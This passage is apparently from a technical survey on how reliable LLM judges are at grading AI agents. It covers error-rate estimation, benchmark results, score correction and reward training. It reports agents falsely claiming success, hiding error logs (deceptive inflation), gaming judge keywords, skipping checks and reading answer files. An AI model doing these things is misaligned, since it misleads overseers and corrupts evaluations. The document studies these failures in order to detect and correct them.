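A developer can spot a very bad judge with 20 labeled failures, but a usable estimate of the false-pass rate needs 100 or more, and halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many. Estimating the false-fail rate takes the same number of labeled successes. If a judge makes no errors on $n$ runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Mohammadi's best judge wrongly failed none of 100 correct runs, which gives an interval of 0% to 4% for its false-fail rate. A developer who wants separate figures for five task types needs this many labeled runs for each type.

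Failures are scarce when the agent is good. If 85% of runs succeed, a random sample needs about 670 runs to include 100 failures. The developer can instead label equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs, as long as the results are weighted by how many runs the judge accepted and rejected overall. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 runs and rejects 100. The developer labels 100 of the accepted runs and finds that 15 had failed, then labels all 100 rejected runs and finds that 90 had failed. At that rate, an estimated 135 of the 900 accepted runs had failed, so the false-pass rate is 135 out of 225 failures, or 60%. Without weighting, it would be 15 out of 105, or 14%.

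Repeated runs of one task also provide less information than runs of different tasks, because the judge tends to make the same mistake on every run of a task. Wang and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their confidence intervals.

### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement for agents that use websites. It covers 1,302 runs by four models on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena and two sets of office tasks, WorkArena and WorkArena++. Six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating actions. They mostly read screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, but they could open the environment when the screenshots were not enough. This makes the labels better than ones from the transcript alone, although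 experts checked the environment only if they suspected a problem. When a second annotator labelled one agent's WebArena runs, the two annotators agreed on success for 89.3% of them.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o with a text description of the final page had the highest, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it judged successful had failed. It recognized 83.1% of the successful runs. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena but 63.0% on WorkArena++, whose tasks combine several steps in the same software.

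Judges made many of their errors even though the transcript contained the evidence needed to avoid them. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after adding it to the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge accepted the claim.

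Lù and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with the experts' judgments. The checks had higher precision (83.8%) but accepted only 55.9% of the successes the experts identified. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name. The rules therefore understated the agents' success rates, while the GPT-4o judge usually overstated them. This result applies to the rules in those benchmarks, many of which compare text or web addresses. It does not show that reading the final state is unreliable.

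### Measurements with newer models

*VeriCUA* reports recent figures using labels from the environment. Gemini 3 Flash was both the agent and the passive judge, and each benchmark's official program labeled the runs by checking the final state. One of the benchmarks, ScienceBoard, consists of tasks in scientific software.

| Benchmark | Successes accepted | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
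| AndroidWorld (phones) | 69.7% | 15.4% | 79.3% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 75.0% | 27.9% | 68.2% |
| ScienceBoard | 60.0% | 24.8% | 42.9% |

The judge accepted a smaller share of failed runs on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, yet more than half of the ScienceBoard runs it accepted had failed. The figures imply that only about 24% of all ScienceBoard runs succeeded, compared with 44% on OSWorld, so there were more failures for each success. The judge also rejected between 25% and 40% of successful runs.

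*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions. The paper created failures by swapping the instructions within a pair, so each failed run looked like competent work on a slightly different request. The table gives results for the 528 items that were hardest for three other models.

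| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools to search the recording | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same kind of tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the same kind of tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole recording in one request | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Gemini and Qwen have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen passes nearly four times as many of the failures. On the 683 easier items, Claude scored 94.6% and Qwen 96.0%, so the results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. All of these judges are passive, since their tools search only the recording. The labels also come from the recordings, so the benchmark cannot measure errors caused by latent state. It also does not cover agents that crash, loop or claim work they have not done, because people made the recordings.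 Of all the failure types, the judges identified unwanted side effects least often, such as posting an update to a channel for all staff. Cancelling order 1043 would be the same type of failure, but in these recordings the evidence was on the screen.

High agreement with people in one study does not guarantee a low false-pass rate in another. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that the judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, agreed with people on 85.3% of verdicts in its original study. On their own human-labelled runs, the same judge passed at least 45% of failed runs, while their new verifier passed between 1% and 8%. Some of the improvement may come from the underlying model, because the new verifier used GPT-5.2 and the WebVoyager judge used the older GPT-4o.

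In the phone study, Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models and measured accuracies from 76% to 91%. Whether the judges more often rejected successes or passed failures depended on the model. Of the 48 runs that most methods misjudged with GPT-5-mini, 30 were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78 such runs, and 71 were failures that the judges passed. A developer who replaces the model behind a judge therefore has to measure both error rates again.

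### Failures that the agent reports as successes

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used labels derived from the database to study failed runs whose final message claims success. The main data were 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. False claims of success appeared in nearly half of the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check and change the state. Advani suggests that the user's checks discourage false claims, but one domain with 15 cases cannot establish this.

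Five judges then scored a sample of these runs under several prompts. Advani measures them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. The sample deliberately excluded easier failures, in which the agent admitted failure, so the result does not describe the judges' performance on all failures.

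The judges were also well below the accuracy that the transcripts allow. A simple word-counting classifier trained on labelled runs scored about 0.83 on new tasks from the text alone. The transcripts therefore contained clues that the judges did not use, though not necessarily proof of the outcome. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69, so it had partly learned vocabulary specific to one business.

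Advani's results on a second benchmark, AppWorld, show little about whether judges can detect failure. The best score was only 0.54, which Advani treats as further evidence that judges fail. The test compares false claims of success with failures that the agent admitted. The agent failed the task in both groups, so even a perfect judge would rate them similarly and score near 0.5.

### A judge on a deployed ordering agent

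*Catching One in Five* studies a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the company that built the agent, generated test conversations with varied scenarios and compared the built-in judge with a full human review. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems and the judge caught two, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged none. The title's "one in five" is a rough pooled figure of 18%, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as a precise rate because the batches counted different things.

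The system was better at catching problems that showed in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It missed problems that require comparing turns: items that the agent wrongly treated as being in the cart, orders that went wrong at the confirmation step, and requests to "confirm my order" that referred to a proposal several turns earlier.

The reviewers found the defects by reading the conversations and tool calls. Every defect they counted was therefore visible in the transcript, so missing evidence does not explain these results. They would not have counted a wrong order that appeared only in the kitchen's records.

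The main cause was that the judge's observations did not affect whether a conversation passed. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, 114 of them about the cart or the confirmation step. The scoring form had no category for these, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The program that passed or failed conversations did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The figure of 0 out of 23 therefore measures the whole system and is almost no evidence of how well the model reads.

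Adding the missing categories and connecting them to the final verdict would probably catch many more defects, but it might also produce many false alarms. The paper does not report how many of the 125 notes were correct, and it does not measure how often the judge flags a good conversation. A developer would have to label a sample of the notes before letting them block a release.

### Correcting a reported success rate

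Once the error rates are known, a developer can correct the judge's reported success rate. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q_1$ the share of successes the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of failures it rejects. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the successes and $1-q_0$ of the failures, so its total pass rate is

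$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 70% of an agent's runs, accepts 95% of successes and rejects 60% of failures. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.70 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.55} \approx 0.55.$$

The agent's true success rate is about 55%, 15 points below the reported figure. This judge overstates success when the true rate is below about 89%, where false passes and false fails balance. Above that, false fails outnumber false passes and the judge understates success. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%, for which the errors balance at a true rate of 75%.

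The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. If the 60% came from 100 labelled failures, the earlier table puts the true value of $q_0$ between 50% and 69%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 44% to 61%, before allowing for uncertainty in $p$ and $q_1$. A developer should publish this range with the corrected figure.

When $q_0 + q_1$ is close to 1, the judge passes successes and failures at nearly the same rate, and the correction's denominator is close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this makes the correction unstable and can widen its interval sharply. Very small labelled samples cause similar instability. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels of one kind for its film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

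The formula also fails for a judge that never reports a problem. In one batch of 100 conversations, the ordering agent's system flagged none, although reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues could recover the defect rate only from the human labels, not from the system's output.

When a judge is accurate, correcting for its errors changes the results little for common outcomes but can still matter for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. Where the judge reported about 20% matches, the correction changed the result by less than a percentage point. With the same error rates, a reported 6% would fall to 3.3%, because false matches would make up a large part of the reported matches.

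### How a ranking flips

The correction needs error rates that apply to the agent under test. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes by either of two agents. Agent A succeeds on 60% of runs, and the judge passes 20% of its failures. Agent B succeeds on 50%, but its failures look more convincing and the judge passes half of them. The reported rates are

$$p_A = 0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.65,$$
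$$p_B = 0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.725.$$

B appears to lead by 7.5 points but is actually 10 points behind. Testing both agents on more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Correcting both agents' scores with the same error rates still puts B ahead of A. If the developer tests each agent on 100 runs and pools the failed runs, the judge passes 33 of the 90 failures, a false-pass rate of 37%. The formula then gives 49% for A and 61% for B. With a separate false-pass rate for each agent, it gives their true success rates, 60% for A and 50% for B.

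Agents differ in how convincing their failures are. In Advani's customer-service data, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The judges tended to treat confident wording as a sign of completion, so they would probably favour Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

*AgentRewardBench* includes a case where a judge and the experts ranked two agents in opposite orders. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%, but the GPT-4o judge put Qwen ahead, 52.6% to 50.0%. The judge's gap of 2.6 points is small for a test of at most 100 tasks, but the experts found a gap of 9 points in the other direction. The rule-based checks also put Qwen ahead, 29.5% to 25.6%. In the phone study, the choice of judge changed the rank of some of the 24 agent-benchmark combinations by as many as 13 places.

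A developer who wants to compare agents therefore needs labelled runs from each one. With 100 labelled failures per agent, the interval for the false-pass rate would be about 13% to 29% for A and 40% to 60% for B. These intervals are far enough apart to show that using the same correction for both agents would be wrong.

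## Using the verdict as a reward

Much of the training of agents for graphical interfaces already depends on judges' verdicts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* lists DigiRL, WebRL and ZeroGUI among the systems that use a model's verdicts to select runs for training, and notes that these judges are mostly passive. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts typical runs at 50 to 200 steps, usually with no reward before the end. A false pass therefore reinforces every action in the run, including the one that went wrong.

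### When the error rates are fixed

Suppose the judge's error rates stay the same however the agent behaves. Let $\theta$ again be the agent's success rate, with $a$ for the share of successes that the judge accepts and $f$ for the false-pass rate. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected reward is the same pass rate as in the correction of a reported score,

$$R = a\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (a-f)\,\theta.$$

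$R$ is a straight line in $\theta$. If $a$ is larger than $f$, the line slopes upwards, so the agent with the highest success rate earns the highest reward. The judge's errors only make the line flatter. With 95% of successes accepted and 40% of failures passed, $R = 0.40 + 0.55\,\theta$, so an agent that improves from 50% to 60% gains 5.5 points of reward instead of 10. If $a$ equals $f$, the reward contains no information about success, and if $a$ is smaller than $f$, training makes the agent worse.

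Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, shows that subtracting the average removes the constant $f$ and leaves a signal multiplied by $a - f$. A successful run's expected reward is $(a-f)(1-\theta)$ above the average, and a failed run's is $(a-f)\theta$ below it. A perfect judge would have an $a - f$ of 1. For the passive judge that *VeriCUA* measured, it is 0.54 on AndroidWorld, 0.47 on OSWorld and 0.35 on ScienceBoard.

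A weaker signal means training needs more runs. At a factor of 0.55 and a success rate near 50%, telling two versions of an agent apart takes about three times as many runs as with a perfect judge. At ScienceBoard's rates, it takes about ten times as many.

Error rates can also differ between tasks. Because GRPO compares runs of the same task, each task's $f$ still cancels out, but tasks with a larger $a-f$ have more influence on training. If one version of the agent is better at refunds and another at exchanges, the judge may rank them in the wrong order overall even though it ranks them correctly on each task.

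### When the false-pass rate depends on behaviour

The agent writes much of the transcript, so it can change how its failures look. For example, one agent might report its failures while another always claims success.

| | Reports its failures | Always claims success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Successes accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Failures passed | 10% | 70% |
| Expected reward | 0.525 | 0.80 |

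The rewards are

$$0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.525,$$
$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.80.$$

Training on this reward favours the worse agent by a wide margin. The agent that reports its failures would have to succeed on 82% of its runs to earn 0.80. The agent that always claims success earns more than the other agent if the judge passes more than about 24% of its failures. Models in Advani's data differ widely in how often they falsely claim success, which suggests that differences of this size are realistic.

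By the same formula, the agent that reports its failures gains 0.85 points of reward for each additional percentage point of success and 0.5 for each additional point on the false-pass rate. But it can raise the false-pass rate by rewording its closing message, which is much easier than learning to complete more tasks. The reward for a higher false-pass rate is $1-\theta$ per point, so it is largest for an agent that usually fails, as most agents do early in training or on hard tasks.

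An agent can get a better verdict by not checking its work, even if it never lies. Suppose one version of the shop's agent cancels order 1042, looks it up again, finds the store credit, cannot change it and tells the customer. The judge fails that run. Another version stops at "ok" and the judge passes it, although both versions leave the database in the same state. Training on these verdicts teaches the agent not to check its work, except where a check leads to a repair that the judge can see.

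*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar problem in a training method that rewards parts of a run as well as the outcome. The method uses a judge to help decide whether a run met conditions such as repeated attempts to fix an error. An agent could appear to meet that condition by running the same test command several times. The method therefore adds code that checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. A step that matches a pattern receives −1 and any other step receives 0, so an agent cannot get extra reward by passing these checks.

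### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues work out what training maximises when the evaluator sees only part of the state. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and training maximises that function.

A run passes through a sequence of states $\vec{s} = (s_0, \dots, s_T)$. Its true value, or *return*, is $G(\vec{s}) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$, where $R(s_t)$ is now the true reward of a state and the discount $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its true score $J(\pi)$ is the average return of its runs. The evaluator sees only the observations $\vec{o} = \vec{O}(\vec{s})$ and forms a belief $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})$ about which states produced them.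 The value that the evaluator assigns to a run is the average return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B\big(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}\,').$$

The evaluator prefers one run to another with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference between the values assigned to them, a standard assumption called *Boltzmann rationality*. The usual RLHF algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the states. With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant, so training maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the agent's runs look to the evaluator.

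Lang and colleagues then separate two kinds of error for each run:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\ G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big).$$

$E^+$ is the amount by which the evaluator overestimates the run, and $E^-$ the amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. A bar denotes the average over a policy's runs. Compared with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy $\pi$ shows

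- *deceptive inflation* if $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better;
- *overjustification* if $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the evaluator underestimates it less but it is actually worse.

The theorem assumes deterministic observations. It compares a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under $J$ but not under $J_{\text{obs}}$ with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is optimal under $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not under $J$. Relative to $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem does not rule out that training finds a policy that is optimal under both scores, if one exists.

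A short argument shows why the theorem holds. For every policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if $\bar{E}^+$ rises or $\bar{E}^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

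### The hidden installation error

In the paper's graphics-driver example, the agent should also install a second package, CUDA. It can install CUDA with normal logging, install it while hiding any error messages, or skip it. If the log does not mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the installation having failed with the error hidden, and the remaining probability to the agent having skipped it.

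The following invented values reproduce the effect. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −5 and a skipped installation 0. Half of all installations succeed. If $p_{\text{hide}}$ is 0.5, the evaluator values a log with no mention of CUDA at −2.5, which gives these averages.

| Policy | True score | Score as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 1.0 | 1.0 |
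| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −2.5 |

Training produces an agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these values, a more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, because normal logging looks better once $p_{\text{hide}}$ exceeds 0.8. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own values, and in their experiments the trained agent switched behavior exactly where they predicted.

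Suspicion can also cause harm. If only 20% of installations succeed, normal logging has a true score of −2 and the agent should skip the installation. But an evaluator with $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ scores a skipped installation at −4.5, so the agent learns to choose normal logging to avoid looking suspicious. This is overjustification. Lang and colleagues observed the same choice when they gave their simulated evaluator a $p_{\text{hide}}$ of 0.9. In the shop, a very strict judge could similarly lead an agent to look up every order three times and paste the results into its reply, making each customer wait longer.

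### Correcting for what the evaluator could not see

Lang and colleagues propose giving the learning algorithm a model of the evaluator's beliefs, so that it can look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator saw. Even with the correct belief model and unlimited comparisons, several return functions may fit, because a change in the returns doesn't affect the choices if it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. They call the set of such changes that some reward function could produce the *ambiguity*.

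In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent redirected errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. A return function that assigns a very high value to success with redirected errors can fit the choices perfectly and still lead the agent to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four versions of their installation examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. The corrected method failed in the other version because of the remaining ambiguity. That ambiguity was also present in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck.

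Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is the hard part in practice. However, the paper shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. It also suggests combining many easy judgments based on partial observations with a few laborious ones based on the full state. For the shop, the laborious judgments would require reading the database after a sample of runs.

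### From human evaluators to model judges

The theorem is simpler when the judge returns 1 or 0. Let $G$ be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the judge's average verdict on the run. Then $J$ is the success rate, $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the pass rate, $\bar{E}^+$ is the share of all runs that are false passes and $\bar{E}^-$ is the share that are false fails. The short argument above still works without Boltzmann choices or an explicit belief, because training maximises the pass rate directly. It also works without deterministic observations, since the average can include random differences in what the judge sees. The result therefore applies to any faulty reward, including one from a judge that sees the whole state and misreads it.

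For the two agents in the earlier table, false passes rise from 5% of all runs to 42%, which is deceptive inflation. False fails drop from 2.5% to 2% of runs, so the agent that always claims success also meets the definition of overjustification. They drop only because that agent has fewer successes for the judge to reject, so a small amount of overjustification by this definition doesn't necessarily mean that the agent put effort into impressing the judge.

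The paper's setting differs from a real agent's in ways that affect how far the theorem applies in practice. In the paper, observations depend only on the environment's state, and Lang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that tell people the results of their own actions. A real agent's transcript is full of statements about what its actions achieved. The argument still holds if the verdict depends on those statements, and they give the agent an easier way to look good than redirecting an error log.

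The paper also assumes that the policy sees the full state, whereas the shop's agent does not know that the card has expired. Its policy should therefore be compared with the best one available to an agent with the same information. The definition of deceptive inflation does not include intent, so an agent can meet it without knowing that its report is false.

The evaluator in the theorem does not know which policy produced the runs. Lang and colleagues note that $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ if an ideal evaluator knew the exact policy and how the environment works. A fixed judge gets further from that ideal as training changes the agent. For example, "ok" may mean success 95% of the time at the start of training and 60% at the end. The error rates that a developer measured before training can therefore be wrong by the end.

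Finally, the theorem describes optimal policies, but real training usually stops well short of the optimum. Whether an agent starts to exploit the judge during training depends on its initial behavior and what the reward reinforces.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how the agent changes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automated verifier. They assume that the verifier is fixed and accepts every correct response, so its only errors are false passes, which they call hacks.

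Let $A$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is $A(1-h)$. If $A$ rises from 60% to 80% while $h$ rises from 30% to 50%, the reward goes up by 20 points and correctness drops from 42% to 40%. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever

$$A\,\dot{h} > (1-h)\,\dot{A},$$

which means that the shift towards hacks costs more correct responses than the higher acceptance rate adds.

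Whether hacks take up a growing share depends on how the three groups of responses are related inside the model. Let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. In a simplified model of training with exact gradients, the share of hacks grows if and only if

$$(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + h\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

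In the first term, $v_G - v_N$ is the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones. If the same change also favours hacks over correct responses, the term is positive. In the shop, this could happen if training made the agent more confident and less likely to recheck an order, since such runs rarely show visible trouble. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$ when the directions stay the same, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common.

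In small simulations where 10% of accepted responses were hacks at the start of training, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. Before training an agent, a developer can check the final state for a sample of runs that the judge accepted. If half of those runs failed, training on the judge's verdicts is risky even if its overall accuracy is acceptable.

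Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record whether there are hacks. The record contains the prompts, responses, verdicts, parameters and gradients, but nothing else about correctness. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world and some accepted responses are wrong in another. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and produces the same record. This is the two-states test applied to a whole training run. The result also means that keeping the agent close to its original behaviour, a common safeguard, cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct responses. The proof covers every way in which accepted responses could be right or wrong. A developer who reads the runs may still suspect a problem by drawing on knowledge of the software that is not in the record.

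To test the theory on a language model, the researchers trained the small model Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended in the correct pair but was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned the reward. The model's initial training data mixed 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

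The remedy was to audit accepted responses to find out whether they were really correct. The training update then also moves the model away from the hacks that the audits found. Moya and colleagues remove the part of this correction that would change the acceptance rate, so that in theory any loss of hacks becomes a gain in correct responses. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

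The digit task is much simpler than an agent's work, the audits contained no errors, and the same easy hack was available in every prompt. A customer-service agent may fail in many rare ways that would not appear in a random quarter of its accepted runs. The experiment still shows that information from outside the verifier can be useful even if a developer can collect it for only some of the runs.

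### Retrying until the judge accepts

Instead of changing the agent, a developer can run it on a task until the judge accepts a try or the budget of $N$ tries runs out. If the judge rejects all of them, the last one becomes the answer. In the ProRe paper, Dai and colleagues calculate the final success rate for an agent that succeeds with probability $p_a$ and a judge with accuracy $p_c$. They assume that the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. It then accepts any one try with probability

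$$q = p_a p_c + (1-p_a)(1-p_c),$$

and the final success rate is

$$P_{\text{final}} = \frac{p_a p_c}{q}\big[1-(1-q)^N\big] + p_a(1-q)^N.$$

The fraction is the judge's precision. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the judge accepts at least one of the $N$ tries. The last term covers the cases in which it rejects them all.

With a 50% success rate and four tries, a judge with 88% accuracy gives about 83% final success, and one with 94% accuracy gives about 88.5%. The uncorrected formula gives 86% and 91%, which are slightly too high because its last term gives the final try its ordinary success rate $p_a$. The judge has rejected that try, so its chance of success is only $p_a(1-p_c)/(1-q)$. More tries bring the final rate closer to the judge's precision, here 88% and 94%, but never above it.

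Since precision depends on the agent's success rate, this limit is low for a weak agent. If an agent succeeds 8% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy accepts 7.2% of runs correctly and 9.2% wrongly, so only 44% of the runs it accepts are successes. Dai and colleagues saw this with an agent that succeeded on 7.9% of its tasks. One passive judge was 93.9% accurate on the agent's runs, but its F1 score for finding successes was 22.2%. A judge that rejected every run would have been about 92% accurate.

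If 44% of accepted runs are successes, a training set built from those runs is 56% failures. *VeriCUA* counts a run as a failure when its verifier cannot decide, which can discard some successes but adds no failures to the training set.

### Why more tries may not help

The formula treats attempts as independent. A hidden fact that persists across attempts breaks this assumption for both the agent and the judge. If the card for order 1042 has expired, every attempt from the same starting state produces store credit, and every transcript ends in the same "ok". The judge accepts the first attempt, and further attempts would not have produced a correct refund either. With the average figures of 50% success and 88% accuracy, the formula gives this order an 86% chance of success, but the true chance is zero.

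The effect on the average depends on how many failures recur on every try. Suppose 12% of the shop's orders contain a hidden fact that makes every try fail with a clean transcript, while all other failures are bad luck and visible to the judge. The agent still succeeds on half of all first tries, and the judge is still 88% accurate. Four tries then give a final success rate of 85%, close to the formula's result. But if the other failures also come from conditions that stay the same between tries, the success rate after four tries is still 50%.

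ProRe's results suggest that many failures persist when the agent retries. The system was 93.1% accurate on runs by V-Droid, a phone agent. Retrying under its guidance raised V-Droid's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. If the judge's accuracy was the same in the retry test, Lemma 1 predicts a success rate of 87% after only two tries, or 78% with the correction for the last try. The tasks probably differed widely in difficulty, so many first failures were on tasks where the agent would fail again. Better judging still helped, since the gains were about 4 points larger than with the other judges in the comparison.

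These calculations also assume each attempt starts from the original state. In a live shop, a rejected attempt may already have cancelled the order or issued a refund. Retrying is safest on a copy of the environment, or before the agent takes an action it cannot undo.

### What happened in practice

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for contract and compliance review. One model rewrites an agent's instructions, the agent tries a set of cases again, and the system keeps changes that maintain or raise the score. The model's weights stay the same, but the system still selects behaviour by its score.

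In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords, and changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of them. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent's precision in finding contract defects did not change. The judge had both the text and the reference explanation, so the optimiser exploited a fault in how the judge read the evidence.

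Wrong labels also made the agent's prompt worse. A program that loaded human feedback had marked some faulty contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, its report was scored as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

In early tests, agents could also open files that contained the expected answers. One agent scored 100% on 47 contract cases with access to those files and 68.1% without it. The perfect score revealed the problem because one case was faulty, with an expected answer that no honest reading could produce. Wahi now adds such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

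The researcher rewrote the instructions of a code-quality judge to bring its scores closer to reference scores for 54 code directories, but this had little effect. Four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules lowered exact agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before the score raised agreement to 51.9%. People had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest.

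Wahi concludes that code should be able to overrule the judge. In the resulting system, fixed checks limit the number of edits, reject instructions to read outside files, and make sure the prompt still works. A model reviews only the changes that pass these checks, and the system undoes any change that lowers the pass rate on the training cases. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes, one of which had cut the pass rate on a set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%.

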